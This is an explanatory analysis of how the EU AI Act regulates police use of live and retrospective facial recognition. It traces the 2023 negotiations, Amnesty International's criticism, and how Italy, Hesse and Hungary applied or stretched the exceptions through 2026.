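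Even for a permitted purpose, the police may use live identification only if their country has passed a law that allows it and specifies for which purposes and crimes. A country may allow only some of the purposes, or none, and must notify the Commission of its rules within 30 days of adopting them. The police must then assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. A judge, or an independent authority whose decisions are binding, must approve each use on the basis of objective evidence or clear indications, and must limit its duration, area and the people sought to what is strictly necessary. No one may rely on the software's output alone to make a decision that harms a person legally.

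In an emergency, the police can start scanning without approval but must request it within 24 hours. A recital limits this to cases where getting approval first is "effectively and objectively impossible". If the judge refuses, the police must stop at once and delete the data and results. The same recital exempts input that the police acquired lawfully under other rules, so they could keep ordinary security footage of the same crowd.

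The police must also report each use to the national data protection authority and to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. These regulators send the Commission annual reports, which must include how many requests judges decided and with what result, and the Commission publishes totals. The Act does not expressly require figures on how many faces the cameras scanned or how many false alarms they raised, though anyone judging whether the searches were worthwhile would need both.

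### Who and what the ban leaves out

The ban on live identification in Article 5(1)(h) covers using a system but not selling it. Several neighbouring prohibitions, such as the one on building facial recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping, cover both use and placing a system on the market. A company in the EU may develop and sell live facial recognition software if it meets the duties for high-risk systems, which include an outside assessment. The Act also does not stop a European company from selling the software to police outside the EU. Extending the ban to placing on the market would not have changed this, because the Act defines that term as making a system available in the EU.

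The ban also applies only to law enforcement, including bodies that act on the police's behalf. It does not cover shops, stadiums or town councils acting for other purposes. The Act's recitals leave their use of remote biometric identification to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which prohibits processing biometric data with limited exceptions. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) overstates the case when it says the Act itself already prohibits these uses. Regulators have used the GDPR to stop some of these systems, but the AI Act did not create that protection, and it is not the ban "by all actors" that the coalition wanted.

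Another recital excludes prisons and border control from publicly accessible spaces, although Amnesty's secretary general had asked Parliament for an explicit ban at borders and around detention facilities. The ban may therefore cover an airport's shops, which are open to the public, but not its passport control. Denmark is exempt from these policing rules, and Ireland is partly exempt, because both have opt-outs from EU justice policy.

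The Act leaves a wider gap for national security. It does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even by private contractors. An intelligence service could therefore scan a protest without any of the approvals described above, though national law and the European Convention on Human Rights would still bind it. If the police later used the same system to investigate crime, the Act would apply. The scope of the exemption depends largely on how "exclusively" is interpreted and on who checks a government's claim that a purpose is national security and not policing.

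### Searches of recordings

Retrospective identification has its own, looser rules in Article 26(10). According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, police who run a targeted search for a person suspected or convicted of any criminal offence must request authorization beforehand or within 48 hours. The authorizing body can be an administrative authority if its decisions are binding and a court can review them, and it need not be independent. If it refuses, the police must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it.

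The Act also exempts the "initial identification of a potential suspect" from authorization when it is based on objective facts directly linked to the offence. This exemption covers the most common police search, putting a name to an unknown face, as in most of the New York searches that prompted Ban the Scan.

Every retrospective search by police must be targeted, with a link to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a genuine threat of a crime or a specific missing person. Police must document each use in the case file and send regulators annual reports, but they do not have to notify anyone of each search. As with live identification, they cannot base a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone solely on the software's output. In 2026, lawmakers postponed these duties until 2 December 2027, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

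EDRi's guide argues that police cannot use retrospective identification until their country has changed its law to match the Act. The Act explicitly sets this condition for live identification, but Article 26(10), which covers retrospective identification, only lets countries add restrictions. Police still need a legal basis under data protection law, so EDRi may be right about a country where they have no such basis.

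### Three searches at a demonstration

Suppose police are filming a large demonstration in a country whose law permits live identification for all three purposes. They are looking for a pickpocket, a missing child and a man suspected of a terrorist bombing.

Police cannot use live facial recognition to search for a pickpocket. Theft is not in Annex II, so no judge can approve the search, even in a country where theft carries more than four years in prison. This holds even if the thief belongs to a gang, because the annex covers criminal organizations only when they are involved in its other offences.

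Police can use live facial recognition at a march to search for a bombing suspect or a missing child, even without evidence that the child was abducted. Each search requires a fundamental rights impact assessment, registration of the system and a judge's approval, which might cover the march route for one afternoon. If the child disappeared ten minutes ago, police can start immediately and request approval afterwards. The judge must consider the consequences for everyone affected. The recitals recognize that live identification can discourage people from assembling, but Article 5 has no special rule for demonstrations.

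The next day the police turn to the recordings and can now look for the pickpocket. If a victim's phone caught the thief's face and nobody knows who he is, the police can compare the picture with their stored photographs without authorization. If they have a suspect and want to trace him through footage of the march, they must request authorization within 48 hours. The same two rules apply to the bombing suspect, even though his crime is far more serious.

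The child's case is less clear. The police seem to need no approval under the Act to run a retrospective search for her. The authorization rule covers only people suspected or convicted of an offence, and the search for a specific missing person is one of the links that make a retrospective search lawful. But Article 26(10) also limits each use to what is necessary for investigating a specific crime, which is hard to apply to a lost child. A court might have to settle this.

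Under Parliament's version, the police could not have run any of the three searches live. They could have searched the recordings for the bomber with a judge's approval, and for the child only if a serious crime was involved. Amnesty's version would have banned all six searches. The pickpocket is the clearest example of what Parliament gave up, because the final Act forbids the police to search for him live during the march but lets them search the recordings for him afterwards.

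The recitals define retrospective identification as taking place after "a significant delay", but they do not give a number of minutes or hours. They add that police must not escape the live rules by introducing minor delays. Another recital, reproduced by the German data protection firm DATUREX, says that retrospective searches should use a closed set of lawfully acquired footage and must not become a way around the live ban. Recitals guide judges but do not bind them as the articles do, so it is unclear whether police could lawfully treat a search of hour-old footage as retrospective.

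### The December deal and the reactions to it

The negotiators settled these rules in a three-day trilogue that ended late on 8 December 2023. Police use of biometric surveillance was one of the largest obstacles to a deal, according to Biometric Update's *EU’s provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation*. The talks were closed, so outsiders can work out what the negotiators traded mostly by comparing the texts they started from with the one they agreed on.

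Parliament gave up its unconditional ban on live identification, its extension of that ban to private users and most of its ban on retrospective searches. The governments accepted a shorter list of crimes than they had wanted and several prohibitions that were not in the Commission's draft. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists eight prohibitions from the original law, twice as many as in the 2021 draft. The new ones cover untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security footage, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, some sorting of people by biometric data, and predicting crime from a person's profile alone. The scraping ban addresses Amnesty's complaint about systems built from pictures taken without consent. The texts do not show whether the governments conceded these points in return for the police exceptions.

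Benifei, who had proposed a full ban, said after the deal that "the effort was worth it". Lawmakers defended the exceptions more fully in the Act's recitals, arguing that they cover only "exhaustively listed and narrowly defined situations" in which a substantial public interest outweighs the risks, and that judicial approval and tight limits keep each use proportionate.

Amnesty International rejected this reasoning at once. Hakobyan said the three institutions had "in effect greenlighted dystopian digital surveillance" in all 27 member states and that Parliament had given in to pressure from governments. He repeated Amnesty's arguments against relying on safeguards and for an export ban.

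"Greenlighted" is too strong for live identification. The Act does not itself authorize any police force to use it. Each country must first pass its own law, and according to a recital, the Act is not meant to provide the legal basis for processing personal data. Before 2025, the EU had no explicit ban on live identification. Hakobyan's charge is more convincing as a prediction. EDRi pointed out that no EU country had yet explicitly legalized live facial recognition in public, and a government that wants to do so can now copy its conditions from the Act. His charge is more accurate for retrospective searches, because the Act accepts them for any crime and exempts the most common kind from authorization.

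Commentators gave opposite, incomplete descriptions of the same rule. Biometric Update's trade report *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light for AI* announced a ban, while Amnesty had condemned a decision "to not ban public mass surveillance". Verfassungsblog's legal analysis *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) was closer to Amnesty's view, arguing that the Act fails to ban live identification effectively and still allows broad use of it.

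By the time Parliament approved the final text in March 2024, Amnesty International had widened its criticism, saying that the EU had put the interests of industry and law enforcement ahead of people's rights. Hakobyan objected to the use and export of "draconian AI technologies", unequal protection for migrants, refugees and asylum seekers, and weak rules on accountability and transparency. He urged countries outside the EU to learn from its failure and write stronger laws.

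## What governments have done with the exceptions since 2025

The ban on live identification has applied to police across the EU since 2 February 2025, but the Commission gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement for the Act's prohibitions. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office, national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor share responsibility for enforcement. The Act's penalties chapter has applied since August 2025, so a country with a working regulator could in principle have acted before August 2026.

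The safeguards on retrospective identification were due to take effect in August 2026. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and postponed the duties for most sensitive uses of AI, including remote biometric identification, to 2 December 2027. The delay covers the entire section containing Article 26(10), so until then the Act does not require police to seek authorization before they trace a suspect through recordings.

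Lawmakers gave late technical standards as one of their reasons for the postponement. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published their first standard for high-risk systems in October 2026, according to *AI Act*, a timeline by the European Parliament's research service (Marcelin, 2026). The late standards are a good reason to give manufacturers more time but a poor reason to postpone the rule on authorization, since a police force needs no technical standard to ask a court for permission.

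Police may have even longer to comply for systems they already have. Under the amended Article 111, the rules apply to a high-risk system in service before the new date only if its design later changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A police force that installs retrospective facial recognition software in 2027 could therefore use it for about three years without the authorization the Act requires, subject only to national law and data protection rules. This grace period does not apply to the ban on live facial recognition.

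The Commission published guidelines on the prohibitions on 4 February 2025. They do not bind courts, but they help to interpret the "significant delay" that separates retrospective from live identification. The Commission considers a delay generally significant at least once the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them. Police at a four-hour march would therefore struggle to classify a search of the first hour's footage as retrospective while the crowd was still there. In January, the civil society coalition to which Amnesty belonged had asked the Commission to read the prohibitions broadly and close loopholes. The guidelines partly did so, but police can still wait until the crowd has left and then search the footage.

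### Italy's draft decree

Italy has gone from a blocked police system to a national law and reported live use. Its police had wanted live identification for years, but in 2021 the national data protection authority declared their planned system, SARI Real Time, unlawful. The system would have compared passers-by with a watchlist of up to 10,000 faces. Biometric Update's *Real time facial recognition system deployment blocked by Italian data protection authority* reports that the authority believed this would amount to indiscriminate mass surveillance. Police continued to use SARI on recorded images, which was still its only mode in June 2026, according to the University of Oxford's *AI Justice Atlas* (2026).

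An Italian law of September 2025 instructed the government to write rules for police use of AI. On 10 June 2026, the cabinet discussed a package that included these rules (Consiglio dei Ministri, 2026). The government sent the police decree to parliament on 24 June. Parliament could give opinions on the decree but could not amend it.

The draft set up three kinds of search, each with a different authority in charge. The first, in Article 8, is live identification to prevent a terrorist attack or another serious threat to people's safety, or to find missing people and victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation. According to the Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), which contains the government's explanatory report, a senior police commander sends a reasoned request to the public prosecutor. The prosecutor's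 order must state the purpose, the area, the people sought and a duration of up to 15 days, which the prosecutor can extend. In an emergency, police may start after telling the prosecutor orally. They then have 24 hours to request authorization, and the prosecutor has another 24 hours to decide.

The new Article 359-ter of the code of criminal procedure covers live searches for suspects in the serious crimes on the AI Act's list. A judge decides whether to allow them. Article 10 of the decree covers facial recognition added to security cameras at stadiums, large events and other places with public order concerns. Police may use it only after a crime or an attempted crime, and only to identify people they already suspect. The *questore*, the provincial police chief, chooses a police officer to be responsible for its use.

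The prosecutor's role in Article 8 is legally doubtful. The AI Act requires approval by a judicial authority or an independent administrative one. Italian prosecutors belong to the judiciary, so the government can argue that they qualify. But prosecutors also represent one side in a trial, and Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026) notes that a judge grants such authorizations in other areas of Italian criminal procedure. In *Prokuratuur*, a 2021 Estonian case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a prosecutor who directs the investigation is not independent enough to approve police access to phone records. That ruling applied a different law, but scanning every face in a station is at least as intrusive as reading one person's phone records.

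### The dispute over seven days of faces

Most of the public argument was about Article 10(3) of the draft. It would have let police collect biometric data from everyone who entered a sensitive place or event and store it locally for seven days, in case someone committed a crime there. The government replied that collecting the data was separate from recognizing faces, which would happen only after an offence.

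This defence has some force, because nobody learns who attended a march if the police never run a search. But the software has already turned each face into a template that police can search, so the data is more than video. The data protection authority gave the draft a favourable opinion on 14 July, with conditions. *EU warns Italy over facial recognition* (Magenta, 2026) reports that the authority wanted the text to state explicitly that analysis could take place only after a crime, and that it found the definition of the places too broad.

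Amnesty's Italian section took part through the Rete per i Diritti Umani Digitali, a digital rights network of ten organizations. In its submission to the parliamentary committees, *Osservazioni e raccomandazioni nell'ambito del parere sull'A.G. n. 418*, the network repeated its demand for a total ban on live and retrospective recognition and asked parliament to call for the deletion of Articles 8 and 10. It also argued that the seven-day store breached the AI Act's prohibition on building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of security footage. That reading is plausible, though a court would have to decide whether recording people at a gate counts as "scraping".

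Unlike the June 2021 call for a global ban, the submission also contains detailed fallback requests. If Article 10 stayed, the network wanted demonstrations exempted from it. If Article 8 stayed, it wanted live searches to require a judge's authorization and a limit on how often a prosecutor could renew them, since the draft allowed repeated 15-day extensions. It asked what "dynamic" location of a person meant, because following someone from camera to camera is far more intrusive than spotting them once. It also asked for drug trafficking to be removed from the crimes that justify a live search, although the AI Act allows such searches for that crime.

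The network's best technical point concerned match thresholds, which affect how many innocent people a system flags. The draft left the minimum accuracy and operating thresholds of live systems, and the reference database for retrospective searches, to a later decree by the interior minister. The ministry would also be responsible for the data in retrospective searches, so it would set the rules for its own system. The network wanted the law itself to set these parameters and to require a yearly report to parliament that included error rates, which the AI Act's reporting rules do not expressly cover.

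In *Italy* (2026), a statement of 30 June, Amnesty's international organization criticized a different Italian law, Law 54/2026 on public security, which began as an emergency decree in February. The law lets police hold people for up to 12 hours if officers have reasonable grounds to believe those people may threaten the peaceful conduct of a demonstration. Police first used the power on 29 March, against 91 people at a banned vigil in Rome. Both this law and the AI decree give police new powers over people at demonstrations.

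### The Commission's warning and the approved text

On 29 July 2026 the government tried to speed the decree through parliament, and the opposition accused it of creating a police state. The next day, a Commission spokesperson told a press briefing that the Act's ban on live identification in public spaces was "a clear prohibition" and that the Commission did not want AI to monitor people's daily movements.

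Italian coverage treated this as a veto. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition* (2026) presents it as confirmation that storing biometric data before a crime is incompatible with EU law. The spokesperson's quoted words do not go that far, because they were about live identification, while the disputed paragraph was about storing data for later searches. The spokesperson also said the Commission lacked the facts to judge the Italian case in advance. The remark was made at a press briefing and was not a step in an infringement procedure, the formal process by which the Commission takes a member state to court. Brando Benifei, the former co-rapporteur, said the decree risked allowing mass collection of biometric data and announced an urgent question to the Commission about what it would do.

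The remark still had an effect in Rome. Forza Italia, a party in the governing coalition, objected to the draft, and the lower house's European Affairs Committee suspended its vote. The prime minister's office promised that Italy would continue to comply with the AI Act. The constitutional and justice committees of both houses then backed the decree but asked the government to clarify the reference database and consider separating image recording more clearly from AI analysis.

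Ministers approved the final text on 4 August. In a press release reproduced in ANCE's *Consiglio dei Ministri n. 185 del 4 agosto 2026* (2026), the government describes the text as the first comprehensive set of rules for AI in policing, based on human oversight and responsibility. The table compares the main provisions with the June draft, using press accounts of the approved text.

| | Draft, June 2026 | Approved text, August 2026 |
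|---|---|---|
| Recording at sensitive places | Biometric data kept for seven days | Images kept for seven days, with no biometric processing before a crime |
| Database for preventive live searches | Suited to the purpose | Built for each purpose and deleted when the authorization expires |
| Approval of preventive live searches | Prosecutor | Prosecutor |
| Databases scraped from the internet | Banned | Banned |
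| Data from unauthorized live searches | Deleted, with exceptions | Deleted, except data lawfully obtained on another legal basis |

The first change is a real concession. According to il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026), cameras may record in squares, in stadiums and at marches, but no software may process faces until someone has committed a crime. Until then, the system is ordinary video surveillance with a seven-day limit. After a crime, the campaigners' objection to scanning a whole crowd for one suspect still applies.

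In another respect, Italy's rule is stricter than the AI Act. Article 10 only covers confirming the identity of someone already under suspicion, whereas the Act lets police identify an unknown face without any authorization. How much this restrains the police depends on whether they can still run unknown faces through SARI, a separate tool.

The deputy justice minister, Francesco Paolo Sisto, also promoted as a safeguard the ban on scraped databases, which was already in the draft. He said that prosecutors and judges would share control "in a diversified way", which il Giornale reported as a new double check. But the draft already divided the work between them, and according to a later account of the approved Article 8, the prosecutor still decides alone. Sisto also argued more broadly that "the machine decides nothing", because AI only assists investigators. Human review can prevent a wrongful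 arrest, but it does not reduce the number of faces scanned.

The decree had still not appeared in Italy's official gazette in September. Cimmarusti (2026), in *Facial recognition: the Government's decree is delayed*, reports that one reason was the exception for data "lawfully obtained on another legal basis". If police run a live search without valid authorization, they must stop and delete all data except what falls under this exception. The AI Act's recitals contain a similar exemption. The data protection authority had asked the government to define in law when police could keep such data, but the government only referred to an existing decree on police data. The authority's chairman, Pasquale Stanzione, said facial recognition had significant investigative value if police used it in a limited way and with all the necessary safeguards.

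*Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) reported on 1 October that live use had begun. If so, Italy moved very fast, since the decree was still unpublished a few weeks earlier and the draft had left the accuracy thresholds to be set by a further ministerial decree.

### Hesse and Hungary

Germany's first live use began in July 2025, when police in the state of Hesse started live identification with cameras in the district around Frankfurt's main station. They use it to search for missing persons, victims of crimes such as trafficking, and people suspected of planning terrorist attacks. Hesse requires a court order for each person sought, which Amnesty's Italian network had requested as a fallback but which would not satisfy Amnesty's main demand. German ministers had resisted wider exceptions in the Council less than three years earlier, so their position in Brussels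 was a poor guide to what police in Germany would later do.

In March 2025, Hungary's parliament passed a law that let police ban events such as Budapest Pride and use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway, a purpose far outside the Act's exceptions. Participants risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints, about €500. Amnesty campaigned against the ban. The march went ahead on 28 June with at least 100,000 people, by most estimates, and the police later announced that they would not take action against participants.

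Hungarian police could not lawfully have used live facial recognition to search for people at a banned march, because attending one is not on the AI Act's list of serious crimes. Searching recordings afterwards would probably fail the Act's test too, because Article 26(10) requires a link to a crime except in missing-person cases, and Hungarian law treats attendance as a minor offence rather than a crime. But that test does not apply until December 2027. Until then, someone identified from footage of a banned march would have to rely on data protection law and the European Convention on Human Rights, under which the Strasbourg court has already ruled for a peaceful protester in *Glukhin v. Russia*.
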